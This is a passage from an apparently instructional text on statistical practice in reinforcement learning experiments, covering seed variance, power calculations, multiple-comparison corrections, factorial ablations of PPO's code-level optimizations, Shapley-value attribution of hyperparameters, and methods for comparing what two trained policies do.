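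Agarwal and colleagues also recommended the stratified bootstrap, which resamples runs separately within each task so that every resample contains the same mix of tasks. They also used the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a random run from one arm beats a random run from the other. In *Why2Speak*, the bonus arm has the larger dependence gap in six of the nine possible pairings and ties in one. Counting the tie as half gives 6.5/9, or an estimated 72%. This is easier to interpret than a difference in means, but it is still based on six runs.

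### Separating seeds, maps and evaluation noise

*Memory or a Clock?* used 60 training runs to measure where the variation in scores comes from. An agent in a small grid has 32 steps to pick up a red ball and sees only the area in front of it. The study compared an LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next, with an MLP, which has no memory. It trained each network with 30 seeds and tested every final policy on 64 maps, then repeated the test three times with new random draws of the policy's actions.

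The LSTM succeeded in 84.0% of attempts and the MLP in 58.9%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap was 20.8 to 29.5 points, and the LSTM did better on 29 of the 30 seeds and tied on the other. The study used further controls to test whether memory explains this gap.

The analysis divides each result into five parts:

y_smr = μ + a_s + b_m + (ab)_sm + e_smr

Here y is 1 if the policy from seed s succeeds on map m in repetition r, and 0 if it fails. The overall average is μ, a_s is how good that seed's policy is in general, and b_m is how easy the map is for every policy. The seed-by-map term (ab)_sm allows a policy to be unusually good or bad on a particular map, and e_smr is evaluation noise.

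The table gives the estimated variances for the MLP, with success measured from 0 to 1. Its last column shows how much each source adds to the differences between runs when each policy plays the same 64 maps once.

| Source | Variance in one attempt | Contribution to a run's score |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.0032 | 0.00320 |
| Map | 0.0911 | 0 |
| Seed by map | 0.0184 | 0.00029 |
| Evaluation noise | 0.1313 | 0.00205 |

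Evaluation noise is by far the largest source of variance in a single attempt, but averaging over 64 maps divides its variance by 64, which leaves it at 37% of the variance between runs. Averaging over maps does not reduce the seed's contribution. Unlimited testing would reduce the standard deviation between runs from 7.4 points to 5.7, and only more training runs could reduce the error of the average further.

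When both arms use the same maps, the map term cancels for a claim about those maps, but a claim about new maps must include it. For the MLP, 64 maps leave an uncertainty of about ±7 points from the maps alone, however many seeds are run. Reducing that to ±5 would take about 140 maps, before counting any other source of error. The same applies to language models, with test questions in place of maps. Whether to add questions or runs depends on which of the two the result should generalize to.

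From these variances, the study calculated how many paired seeds would detect a gap between the networks with 80% power:

| Measure | 10-point gap, one test per run | 10-point gap, three tests per run | 5-point gap, one test per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final success | 11 | 9 | 43 |
| Area under the learning curve | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| "Task acquired" (yes or no) | 93 | 46 | 369 |

The yes/no verdict performs badly because it depends on a threshold. A run counts as having acquired the task if its success rate reaches 75% at two consecutive checkpoints, each tested once on 32 maps. When a policy's true rate is near 75%, chance can shift the measured rate by several points and decide the verdict. Retesting the same saved policies changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs. The study attributes 76% of the verdict's variation to evaluation noise, though with a wide margin of error. More tests per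 run therefore make the verdict more reliable, but they hardly improve the measurement of final success.

The area under the learning curve appears to be the most efficient measure because the columns compare gaps of equal size, but the real gaps differed. The LSTM's lead was 25.1 points in final success and 5.8 in area, because both networks did poorly early in training. By the same formula, detecting those gaps would take two seeds for final success and six or seven for area. The verdict was also adequate for a difference this large, since 26 LSTM runs acquired the task and no MLP run did.

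These figures apply to one small task. They also rest on the normal approximation, which underestimates the number of seeds needed when samples are small. A t-test would need about 13 paired seeds instead of 11 to detect a 10-point gap. All 60 runs and their tests took about six and a half hours on a laptop. Researchers whose tasks need more compute could use the same method to estimate these quantities in a pilot.

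### Noise in different behaviours of the same policies

The number of runs needed also depends on which behaviour the researcher wants to explain. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports three repeated runs, which used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. Accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The share of answers that did not use the requested format varied much more, at 10%, 41% and 3%, while the reasoning was always in Greek.

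Much of the drop in accuracy came from logic questions, where the score fell from about 55% to 36%. The paper attributes such swings to how readily the model answers "unknown". In one arm, changing the seed reduced the share of true statements the model recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, without affecting the other two answer classes. One unstable tendency can therefore cause a large variance in an average over many questions.

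The consistency of the language of reasoning is limited evidence of stability, since a measure at its maximum has little room to vary. The paper treats the length of the reasoning as better evidence, at 132, 148 and 152 words, but relative to its average, length varied slightly more than accuracy did. Length is still easier to study because the number of runs needed depends on Δ/σ, not σ alone, and the effect on length is so large. The original model used a median of 1,010 words, and a comparable fine-tuned model used 150. That difference is about 80 times the standard deviation between seeds, while the largest accuracy effects were between one and two standard deviations.

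Researchers therefore cannot safely use the run-to-run variation in one behaviour to estimate the variation in another. Mendi and Bent regard a difference in decision quality between their two rewards, 0.520 against 0.549 on a scale from 0 to 1, as within run-to-run variation. That is plausible, but their paper reports seed results for the dependence gap, not for decision quality.

### Multiple comparisons and plans made in advance

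Testing many design choices increases the chance of at least one false positive. If 20 independent comparisons all have no true effect, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 64%. The same happens when a researcher tests one pair of arms on 20 behaviours.

Colas and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level α by the number of comparisons m. This keeps the chance of any false positive below α but requires more runs. With ten comparisons, the level for each falls from 0.05 to 0.005, and detecting a 5-point effect with σ = 5 takes 27 runs per arm instead of 16. Holm's method gives the same protection and rejects at least as many false null hypotheses. It compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next smallest with α/(m − 1) and so on, and stops rejecting at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold.

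These corrections only work if researchers count all the comparisons they could have reported, including those they left out. In one of Verma's experiments, the method that led on validation accuracy at step 40 came fourth on highest training reward within 100 steps. Either measure is defensible, but choosing one after seeing the results amounts to an uncounted comparison. *Why2Speak* tested two versions of the bonus, which differed in how they altered the reasoning. One scored 0.549 on decision quality and the other 0.500, while the accuracy reward scored 0.520. Mendi and Bent disclose both versions, but reporting only one could have made the bonus look either better or worse than the accuracy reward.

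Adding runs until the result becomes significant has a similar effect. With five evenly spaced tests, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. Fixing the number of runs in advance avoids this, as does using sequential tests, which account for repeated testing.

Before its main experiment, *Memory or a Clock?* set out a plan that fixed the networks, the length of training and a rule for generating the seeds, so nobody could quietly replace an unlucky run. Three seeds came from a pilot with known results, but they make up only a tenth of the sample. For the later controls, the plan required a main effect to be at least 15 points and significant after Holm's correction. One gap had a corrected p-value of 0.041 but was only 3.3 points, so the study reported it as not supporting the hypothesis. The correction also counted a planned comparison that the study never ran. The study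 reported arms added after looking at the results as exploratory and gave no verdict on them.

The plan was not publicly registered, so readers must rely on the study's own records. Even so, a written threshold separates the question of whether an effect exists from whether it is large enough to matter. Readers can confuse the two when interpreting a p-value.

### When a few runs are enough

Large effects can be detected with few runs. If σ is known to be 5 points from earlier experiments, a 20-point difference between two single runs is 2.8 standard errors, which is reasonable evidence of an effect. This assumes that the new arms vary as much as the old ones did, which may not be true. The pilot for *Memory or a Clock?* had three seeds, on which the LSTM led by 17 to 42 points, and the larger experiment confirmed the lead. The study calculates that three paired seeds can detect a 20-point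 gap, but this again relies on the normal approximation. A t-test that estimates σ from the same runs would need about five.

One run is also enough to show that something can happen. Mendi and Bent trained a single policy with a reward that penalized missed opportunities to speak. It missed 15.8% of them, compared with 57.9% for the starting model, and still wrote out its reasoning every time. They claim only that such a policy is possible. The policy also spoke at 79% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, so the run does not show that the approach is useful.

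Claims about one finished system do not require retraining. Verma defends a single-run measurement of a technique for speeding up text generation on the grounds that results varied little across prompts and sampling settings. The same reasoning would not justify claiming a 2-point gain from a new reward, because that claim also covers other training runs.

When compute is scarce, researchers can sometimes spread their runs over several conditions instead of repeating one. Rainbow did this with 57 games. The Greek-language study combined 15 separately trained models to test the effect of a second training phase, and found a difference of 6.9 points (p = 0.0008, permutation test). No single pair of those models could have supported the claim. This approach estimates an average over the conditions, so it can hide interactions. It also requires that the other differences between the models not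 be correlated with the one under study.

Single runs are also a reasonable way to screen many ideas before repeating the promising ones. The repeats should use new seeds, and their results should be analysed without the screening run, which was selected partly through luck. A researcher who cannot run the repeats can still report the observation as provisional. Verma later checked the book's earlier claims against the power formula and withdrew the claim that 4-bit weights caused no loss of quality, which had come from one seed.

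## From 2020: which part of the training code is responsible

PPO generally reached higher returns than TRPO on simulated control tasks, and researchers commonly credited its clipping rule. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the standard PPO code also contained nine changes that the PPO paper barely described or left out. It calls these *code-level optimizations*, meaning deliberate changes to how an algorithm operates that appear only in its implementation or that its description treats as minor details. The choice of programming library does not count. The corresponding TRPO code lacked these changes, so comparing the two programs could not separate the effect of the changes from that of the clipping rule.

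| Code-level optimization | What it does |
|---|---|
| Value clipping | Applies PPO-style clipping to the critic's estimates |
| Reward scaling | Divides rewards by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards |
| Orthogonal initialization | Draws the initial weights by a special scheme, at a scale that varies between layers |
| Learning-rate annealing | Lowers the learning rate during training, on some tasks |
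| Reward clipping | Caps rewards, usually at ±5 or ±10 |
| Observation normalization | Rescales observations to mean 0 and variance 1 |
| Observation clipping | Caps observations, usually at ±10 |
| Tanh activations | Uses the hyperbolic tangent function between network layers |
| Gradient clipping | Shrinks the gradient, which sets the direction and size of an update, if it exceeds a fixed length |

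### Sixteen versions of PPO

Engstrom and colleagues had limited computing resources, so they ablated only the first four optimizations in the table. Turning each one on or off gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations. They trained all 16 on Humanoid, a simulated human-like body, and on Walker2d, a simulated pair of legs that moves in a plane. For each configuration they tried a range of learning rates with five seeds per rate, then kept the rate with the highest mean return, which left 80 agents per task.

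They had good reason to choose the learning rate separately for each configuration. A rate that works well with scaled rewards may be far too high without scaling, so an ablation at one fixed rate would combine the effect of removing scaling with the effect of a poorly suited learning rate. Retuning slightly changes the question to how much an optimization adds once the developer has adjusted the learning rate to it.

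Because the design includes every combination of the four optimizations, all 80 agents contribute to each of the four comparisons. Forty agents had reward scaling and forty did not, and the other three optimizations appear equally often in both groups. Reward scaling, annealing and initialization each had a marked effect on returns, and PPO needed all three to reach the highest returns in the search. The paper does not include value clipping among these. It presents the results as histograms and does not estimate interactions, although the 16 configurations would allow it. The agents in the histograms also appear to have been used to choose the learning rate, in which case lucky seeds inflate the returns somewhat.

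### PPO and TRPO with and without the optimizations

A second experiment separated the effect of the update step, the rule that limits each change to the policy, from the effect of the code-level optimizations. PPO-M ("minimal") has PPO's clipping but none of the optimizations. TRPO+ is TRPO with optimizations taken from PPO's code. Together with ordinary PPO and TRPO, these form a two-by-two design. Engstrom and colleagues trained at least 80 agents for each estimate. The table gives mean returns with 95% bootstrap intervals.

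| Task | PPO | PPO-M | TRPO+ | TRPO | AAI | ACLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3292 (3157–3426) | 2735 (2602–2866) | 3050 (2976–3126) | 2791 (2709–2873) | 242 | 557 |
| Hopper | 2513 (2391–2632) | 2142 (2008–2279) | 2466 (2381–2549) | 2043 (1948–2136) | 99 | 421 |
| Humanoid | 806 (785–827) | 674 (656–695) | 1030 (979–1083) | 586 (576–596) | 224 | 444 |

The last two columns are indices that summarize the effects of the update step and the optimizations:

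AAI = max{ |PPO − TRPO+|, |PPO-M − TRPO| }

ACLI = max{ |PPO − PPO-M|, |TRPO+ − TRPO| }

The names stand for "average algorithmic improvement" and "average code-level improvement", but each index is the larger of two absolute differences, not an average. On Walker2d, changing the update step makes a difference of 242 with the optimizations and 56 without them, so AAI is 242.

Signed averages support the main conclusion more strongly. Averaged over the two update steps, the optimizations add 408 points on Walker2d, 397 on Hopper and 288 on Humanoid. Replacing TRPO's step with PPO's adds 93 points on Walker2d and 73 on Hopper, but subtracts 68 on Humanoid. Most of PPO's advantage over TRPO in these experiments therefore came from the optimizations.

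Engstrom and colleagues also say that the choice of algorithm does not seem to matter significantly once the use of optimizations is fixed. Their Humanoid results contradict this. PPO's step scored 88 points higher than TRPO's without the optimizations and 224 points lower with them, and the two algorithms' intervals don't overlap in either case. The optimizations added 132 points to PPO and 444 to TRPO, an interaction of 312 points, which is roughly ten times its standard error. On Hopper the interaction was about 50 points, well within the noise.

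Part of the Humanoid interaction may come from how TRPO+ was assembled. PPO's optimizations came from a public code library, whereas Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination for TRPO+. They also added a schedule for TRPO's limit on policy change, as a counterpart to PPO's learning-rate annealing. On Humanoid, the final TRPO+ differed from TRPO in the strength of that limit and in a setting for estimating how good each action was. The 444 points therefore measure the effect of a retuned package that differs from the one used in PPO.

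### PPO without clipping

Engstrom and colleagues then trained PPO with optimizations but no clipping. It scored 2867 on Walker2d, 2371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. All three means are higher than PPO-M's, and the paper concludes that PPO can perform well without clipping. It also reports "little difference" from standard PPO, which fits the Humanoid result and arguably the Hopper result. On Walker2d, however, the version without clipping scored 425 points less than standard PPO, and the intervals do not overlap.

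This comparison also involved retuning. The search for the no-clipping version covered combinations of the optimizations as well as numerical settings, and it ended with a policy learning rate 5 to 7.5 times lower than standard PPO's. A lower learning rate also keeps successive policies close together, so it may have partly replaced clipping. The experiment shows that a developer can replace clipping with some loss of performance on one task, but not what would happen if someone removed clipping from standard PPO and changed nothing else. The paper also does not report a version with neither clipping nor the optimizations, so its results cannot show how the two interact.

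Measurements taken during training help explain why clipping matters less than is often assumed. Suppose an action has probability 0.50 and turns out better than expected. With the usual clipping range of 0.2, PPO stops rewarding increases beyond 0.60, where the ratio of the new probability to the old is 1.2. But at the start of an update every ratio is exactly 1, so the first step is the same as it would be without clipping. If that step is large, it may raise the probability to 0.70. The clipped objective then stops pushing the probability up, but it does not push it back down.

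On Humanoid, the largest ratios between successive policies consistently exceeded the limit for both PPO and PPO-M. Engstrom and colleagues also measured the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. TRPO limits this quantity directly. PPO and PPO-M also constrained it well, but it rose throughout training for PPO-M, while for PPO it peaked about halfway and then fell. Both used the same clipping rule, so the optimizations and their associated tuning changed how the policy moved during training as well as its final return.

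### Components that depend on each other

Interactions between components can make an attribution unreliable. In an invented example, a training program scores 40 without components A and B, 42 with A alone, 41 with B alone and 60 with both.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 40 | 41 |
| With A | 42 | 60 |

If a researcher starts from the full program and removes one component at a time, removing A lowers the score by 60 − 41 = 19 points and removing B lowers it by 60 − 42 = 18. These add up to 37, although the total gain from both components is 20. A researcher who instead adds each component alone to the bare program finds gains of 2 and 1, and might reasonably discard both. If she adds them cumulatively, whichever component comes second appears responsible for nearly all the gain.

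The *main effect* of a component is its average effect over the settings of the other:

main effect of A = (2 + 19)/2 = 10.5

main effect of B = (1 + 18)/2 = 9.5

The interaction is the amount by which the effect of A changes when B is present:

interaction = 19 − 2 = 60 − 42 − 41 + 40 = 17

Calculating the interaction from B's side gives the same number, 18 − 1. Some software and textbooks divide it by two or four, so readers need to check the definition before comparing interactions across papers.

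The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, divides a total among contributors by averaging what each adds over all the orders in which they could join. If A joins first, it adds 2 and B then adds 18. If B joins first, it adds 1 and A then adds 19. The averages are 10.5 for A and 9.5 for B, which match the main effects and add up to the full gain of 20. The same calculation on Walker2d divides PPO's 501-point lead over TRPO into 408 for the optimizations and 93 for the update step. A single path from TRPO to PPO could give a very different answer. On the path through TRPO+, the optimizations account for 259 points and the step for 242.

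A's Shapley value of 10.5 is its share of the credit for the whole change in score, but no actual edit to the invented program changes the score by that amount. A developer deciding whether to delete A from the finished program needs the figure of 19, and one deciding whether to add A to the bare program needs 2.

### One-at-a-time and factorial designs

A *full factorial* design trains every combination of settings, which means Lᵏ configurations for k choices with L settings each (Krishnamachari, 2026, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for new researchers). A *fractional factorial* design trains a carefully selected subset. The table compares the options for nine on/off choices, the number of code-level optimizations in PPO.

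| Design | Configurations | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one at a time | 10 | The effect of each component with all the others present |
| Add one at a time | 10 | The effect of each component with all the others absent |
| Fractional factorial | 32 | Main effects, if interactions among three or more components are negligible |
| Larger fractional factorial | 128 | Main effects and every two-way interaction, if more complex interactions are negligible |
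| Full factorial | 512 | All main effects and interactions |

With five seeds, the full design would take 2,560 runs per task for each learning rate tried. Krishnamachari considers one-at-a-time sweeps a sensible start when there are many settings and little time, but warns that they miss any benefit that requires two settings to be right at once. For nine components, the two one-at-a-time designs together take 20 configurations. A large gap between a component's two results, such as 2 and 19 in the invented example, shows that the component interacts with others but not which ones.

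Fractional designs use fewer runs but make some effects indistinguishable. Suppose the invented program has a third component, C, that does nothing. A standard half-size design trains only four of the eight combinations: A alone, B alone, C alone, and all three together. The scores are 42, 41, 40 and 60. Comparing the runs with and without A gives (42 + 60)/2 − (41 + 40)/2 = 10.5, which is correct, and B's estimate is also correct at 9.5. But the same calculation for C gives (40 + 60)/2 − (42 + 41)/2 = 8.5. In these four runs, C is present exactly when A and B are both present or both absent, so half of their interaction appears as an effect of C. Training more seeds would not remove this error. The researcher has to train some of the missing combinations or have another reason to believe that A and B do not interact.

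Full factorial designs need fewer runs to test main effects than separate comparisons do. By the earlier power calculation, detecting a 5-point effect when σ is 5 points takes 16 runs per arm, or 32 in total. Testing A and B separately against a shared baseline would take 48 runs. A two-by-two design with 8 runs per configuration tests both main effects with 32, because every run counts towards both.

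Interactions are harder to detect than main effects. With n runs per configuration and standard deviation σ, the standard error is σ/√n for a main effect and 2σ/√n for the interaction as defined here. Detecting an interaction of 5 points therefore takes four times as many runs as detecting a main effect of the same size, 128 instead of 32. A small comparison can reveal a large interaction but may miss a moderate one.

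### Dividing variance and dividing credit

Factorial tables become unwieldy with dozens of numerical settings. *Functional ANOVA* (functional analysis of variance) measures how much of the variation in performance across a range of configurations comes from each setting and each combination of settings. *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (van Rijn and Hutter, 2018) describes the procedure. A researcher trains many configurations and fits a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to predict performance from the settings. For each value of a setting, the method averages the predictions over all values of the other settings. Subtracting the overall mean from this average gives the setting's own effect. For a pair of settings, the method averages over all the others in the same way, then subtracts the overall mean and both individual effects to get the interaction.

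In the invented example, the overall mean is 45.75, and the mean is 51 with A and 40.5 without it. A's own effect is therefore +5.25 or −5.25, with a variance of 27.6. B's variance is 22.6 and the interaction's is 18.1. The three variances add up to 68.2, the variance of the four scores, so A accounts for 40% of it, B for 33% and the interaction for 26%.

These shares do not show whether a component helps or harms, because squaring removes the sign. They also depend on the range of values each setting can take. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two settings that each add one point to the score when they have the right value. If the first has two possible values and the second has ten, the first has a variance of 0.25 and the second only 0.09, because nine of those ten values give the same score. Ranking the settings by variance would make the first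 look nearly three times as important, although both are worth one point.

Wever and colleagues instead apply Shapley values to hyperparameters. In their simplest version, the researcher chooses a default configuration and a new one. For every subset S of the settings,

v(S) = performance with the settings in S taken from the new configuration and all the others from the default.

The Shapley value of a setting is the average change in v when that setting is switched from its default to its new value, taken over all orders in which the settings can be switched. The method can also assign values to groups of settings. A positive interaction means that the settings reinforce each other, and a negative one means that they are partly redundant. With three or more settings, a Shapley value need not equal the main effect. For three settings, it gives a weight of one-third each to the cases where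 the other two are both absent or both present, and one-sixth to each case where only one is present, whereas a factorial main effect weights all four cases equally.

Another version measures how much performance a developer could gain by tuning the settings in S and leaving the rest at their defaults, so the credit each setting gets can depend on the defaults. If the defaults are already optimal, every setting scores zero, while the functional ANOVA shares stay the same. Van Rijn and Hutter prefer functional ANOVA partly because it does not depend on a particular default. In their preliminary experiments, fixing a very important hyperparameter at a good default made it look unimportant.

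The two versions of Wever and colleagues' method can give different results for the same training setup. For a language model, comparing a tuned configuration with the default attributed most of the improvement to the initial learning rate. The tuning version assigned equal importance to the learning rate and the optimizer's momentum, with a negative interaction between them. The search had happened to improve the learning rate, but adjusting momentum instead could have brought a similar gain.

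Both methods need many evaluations. With nine components, exact Shapley values require all 512 subsets, so Wever and colleagues propose predicting most of the results with a fitted model. The attribution then depends on how well that model has learned the interactions. In one of their tests, an automatic tuning program identified the most important hyperparameters early in a budget of about 6,000 evaluations but needed many more evaluations to learn how they interacted.

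### More than 50 choices and 250,000 agents

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, examined far more of the training code for on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which learn mainly from data that the current policy has just collected. They built one program in which they could vary more than 50 design choices, including the loss function, network size, initial weights, normalization and optimizer. They checked that it matched PPO's published performance with PPO's settings, then trained over 250,000 agents.

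Sampling all the choices at random did not work, because the resulting agents barely learned. If each of 50 choices had a 10% chance of drawing a setting that prevents learning, only about 0.5% of configurations would avoid them all. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore divided the choices into eight groups, putting together those they expected to interact. In each experiment they sampled one group at random and kept the other choices fixed at a configuration close to standard PPO. They included the learning rate in every group because it probably interacts with many other choices.

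Each experiment used 2,000 or 4,000 random configurations per task and ran each configuration with three seeds. A run's score was its average return over the whole of training, which favours agents that learn quickly. A configuration's score was the median of its three runs' scores.

Andrychowicz and colleagues measured the effects in two ways. They compared the 95th percentile of the scores for each value of a choice, which is roughly the best score a developer could expect after trying 20 random configurations of the rest of the group. They also checked which values appeared unusually often among the best 5% of configurations. Both methods judge a choice by how it performs when the other settings are good. In the invented example, the best score is 60 with A and 41 without it, a difference of 19, whereas the average difference is 10.5. These methods suit a developer who will tune the other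 settings, but they do not measure the effect of changing one setting and leaving the rest alone.

Most surprisingly, training went much better when the policy's first actions centred on zero, varied little and hardly depended on the observation. Shrinking the initial weights of the policy network's last layer raised performance on Humanoid by 66%, yet publications rarely mentioned this choice. Apart from that scaling, most initialization schemes performed similarly. These results help to separate the effects of orthogonal initialization and layer scaling, which Engstrom and colleagues' ablation treated as one optimization.

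Other results differ from those of the earlier study. Annealing the learning rate brought only small gains, except on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, where the gain was 15%. Value clipping reduced performance at every threshold tested. Normalizing the critic's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but significantly harmful on Walker2d, where Engstrom and colleagues had found a related form of normalization helpful. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that an interaction with value clipping might explain this, and they say they switched value clipping off for the normalization experiment. However, their appendix lists value clipping among the default settings and does not mention switching it off, so the explanation remains uncertain.

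The two studies also appear to disagree about clipping the policy update. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that PPO's loss function did better than five alternatives on four of the five tasks and was among the best on the fifth. Because randomly sampling settings might favour a loss that is easy to tune, they repeated the comparison with the best loss-specific settings for each loss, and PPO still led on Ant and Humanoid. Engstrom and colleagues tested different alternatives and measured performance differently. It is plausible that clipping makes good settings easier to find and that a careful search can often find them without it.

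All five tasks are simulated locomotion in the same physics engine, which limits how far the recommendations apply. For example, the study found no benefit from special handling of attempts that run out of time, but all its tasks allowed 1,000 steps. The parcel robot from the opening example is limited to 100, so the result might be different there. The design also misses most interactions between choices in different groups. Andrychowicz and colleagues say they do not claim any loss function is better in general, since some of the alternatives were meant for other settings.

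### Whether strong interactions are rare

Researchers could often do without factorial designs if strong interactions were rare, and there is evidence that they are rare among numerical settings. In *AutoML Loss Landscapes*, Pushak and Hoos (2022) found that in most cases only a few hyperparameters interacted strongly. A summary of this research, *Algorithm Configuration Landscapes*, describes a deliberately naive procedure that tunes each parameter once, in random order. In every case tested, the procedure was very likely to find a configuration statistically tied with the best. Wever and colleagues found that interactions among at most three hyperparameters explained most of the variation in their benchmarks.

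But successful one-at-a-time tuning does not show that effects are independent. Suppose performance depends only on the product of two settings and is best when the product is 1. Whatever value the first setting has, a developer can reach the optimum by adjusting the second. Yet raising the second setting from 1 to 2 harms performance if the first is 1 and helps if the first is 0.5. *Algorithm Configuration Landscapes* similarly reports that although the naive procedure succeeded, models that assumed no interactions were unsafe, probably because strong compensating interactions occasionally occur.

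Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, provide another reason to expect simple behaviour near good settings. They trained 1,024 configurations in each of three scenarios: pretraining a language model, fine-tuning one and classifying images. Near the best settings, the average loss was approximately quadratic, and this region covered between a third and half of the search space. The effective number of hyperparameters could also be smaller than the nominal one.

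But a quadratic curve can contain interactions. If the loss is (x + y)², where x and y are the distances of two settings from their best values, there is only one effective hyperparameter, the sum. The loss expands to x² + 2xy + y², and 2xy is an interaction. A low effective number of hyperparameters can therefore result from strong interactions between settings.

These findings apply less directly to code-level optimizations, which are often on/off components that change how the algorithm works. The numerical evidence also comes mainly from supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples or existing text. In 2023, Eimer and colleagues examined hyperparameters in reinforcement learning.

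## From 2021: comparing what policies do, not only what they score

The ablations of Rainbow and PPO judged each arm mainly by its return, but two policies can earn the same return in different ways. Suppose two parcel robots both deliver in 14 steps, one through an empty storeroom and the other through a busy corridor. With the penalty of 0.1 points per step, both earn 8.6 points, because the reward does not depend on whether people are in the way.

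A gap in return is ambiguous too. If a third robot averages 7.6 points, it may take 24 steps on every delivery, or it may usually deliver in 14 steps but run out of time about once in 19 attempts, since it loses 10 points in penalties each time it fails. A poor route and an occasional failure need different fixes, but they can produce the same average return.

### Same states or separate paths

A researcher can put both policies in the same states and compare the actions they choose, or run each policy separately and compare the paths they take. A hypothetical example shows what each comparison misses. A robot moves through a corridor of 20 squares, making one decision on each. Policies A and B both move forward on the first 19 squares. On the last square the corridor forks, and A always turns left to one exit while B always turns right to another.

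Counting how often two policies disagree does not show which disagreements matter. In the same states, A and B choose different actions on only one of 20 squares, or 5%, but that square is the fork, so they always leave by different exits. The rate would also be 5% if they agreed at the fork and differed only at a pillar on square 7, which A passes on the left and B on the right before both reach square 8.

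Comparing the paths immediately shows that the policies take different exits, but it can exaggerate how much they differ. Suppose the fork is on square 5 and each branch continues for another 15 squares. The paths then share only five squares, even though A and B would act alike everywhere except at the fork. Comparing paths also can't show how the policies differ in situations that neither meets during testing. For example, if no test includes a locked door, the paths won't show that A would wait at one and B would ram it.

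The result of a same-state comparison also depends on where the states come from. States recorded while A acts may leave out places that only B reaches, and states from a third robot that rarely reaches the fork would make A and B look almost identical. An agreement rate therefore means little unless the researcher reports how she collected the states.

### The performance difference lemma

The *performance difference lemma* connects the two comparisons by dividing the gap in return between two policies exactly among the states where their choices differ in value.

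Let V_A(s) be the expected return from state s if the agent follows A. Let Q_A(s, a) be the expected return if it first takes action a and follows A afterwards. The *advantage* of the action is the difference:

Adv_A(s, a) = Q_A(s, a) − V_A(s)

From a starting state s₀, the lemma gives B's lead over A as

V_B(s₀) − V_A(s₀) = 1/(1 − γ) × E_{s ~ d_B} [ E_{a ~ B(s)} [ Adv_A(s, a) ] ]

The inner average is over the actions B might take in state s, measured by A's values. The outer average is over the states B visits, weighted by d_B, which counts later visits less because of the discount factor γ. The factor 1/(1 − γ) equals 1 + γ + γ² + …, so it turns a per-step average into a total. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves this version and cites Kakade and Langford (2002) for the lemma.

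The proof adds up the advantages along B's path. On average, the advantage at step t equals rₜ + γV_A(sₜ₊₁) − V_A(sₜ), where rₜ is the reward. In the discounted sum, the value of each new state cancels against the same value at the next step, leaving only B's total return and −V_A(s₀).

For a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, B's lead over A is the sum of the expected advantages along B's path. Suppose A's exit in the 20-square corridor pays 10 points and B's pays 6. On the first 19 squares, B does what A would do, so the advantage is zero. At the fork, turning right is worth 6 points and following A is worth 10, so the advantage is −4 and the whole gap comes from that square.

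The division is more complicated when one decision affects the value of another. In a second invented building, the main corridor ends at an exit worth 6 points, and a side passage leads to two doors worth 2 and 10 points. A stays in the main corridor, but it would choose the 2-point door if placed in the side passage. B enters the side passage and chooses the 10-point door, so it scores 4 points more than A.

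| Decision | B's choices, judged by A's values | A's choices, judged by B's values |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to enter the side passage | 2 − 6 = −4 | 6 − 10 = −4 |
| Which door to take | 10 − 2 = +8 | 0, because A never gets there |
| Total | +4 (B's lead over A) | −4 (A's lead over B) |

In the first calculation, entering the passage counts as a mistake, and B more than makes up for it at the doors. In the second, the whole gap comes from the entrance. Both are correct, and they differ because the choices at the entrance and the doors interact. Removing components from a full program and adding them to a bare one gave different answers for the same reason. Applying the lemma in both directions will reveal many such interactions.

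To estimate an advantage in a simulator, a researcher can restore a state from B's path, take B's action, let A finish the attempt, and compare the result with letting A act from the restored state. This takes many repetitions if the environment is random. A researcher could also use a count of collisions in place of the training reward to locate the difference in collisions, since *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) states a fixed-length version of the lemma for all reward functions. The result applies only to these two trained policies.

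### Disagreements of ability and preference

In *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) investigated whether two policies differ because one is less capable or because they favour different goals. Their agent drives a simulated car that must merge into a lane occupied by another car. It can slow down and merge behind, or speed up and merge in front. A merge earns 1,000 points and a crash loses 1,000. The reward also includes five smaller terms, among them distance to the other car and forward progress. Gajcin and colleagues varied the weight on forward progress and kept the other four fixed.

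Gajcin and colleagues began by collecting *disagreement states*, situations in which the two policies would choose different actions. The first policy drives, and at every step the program checks what the second would do. When the actions differ, the program saves the state, lets each policy drive from there for up to 10 steps, and records where each ends up. The first policy then resumes from the saved state. They ran this procedure for 1,000 episodes per pair of policies.

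They then kept only the disagreements that met three conditions:

- The policies are confident in their different choices. The program converts each policy's predicted returns into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function, and takes the largest share. The average for the two policies must exceed 0.8.
- The policies value the disagreement state similarly. On a scale from 0 to 1, their estimates must differ by less than 0.1.
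- Each policy values the place it reaches about as highly as the other values its own. These estimates must also differ by less than 0.1.

Gajcin and colleagues treat a disagreement between two policies as a difference in ability if one policy's estimated value for its outcome is much lower than the other's. If the policies take different routes but their estimated values are equal, they treat the disagreement as a difference in preference.

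Finally, they used a paired t-test to compare the outcomes of the two policies on each feature of the state, such as speed or position. They included the features that differed significantly in the explanation. In their example, the cautious policy tended to reach states in which the car was slower and not as far along the road.

The counts show why the filtering matters. The cautious baseline gave progress no weight, and the undertrained policies had a tenth of the usual training.

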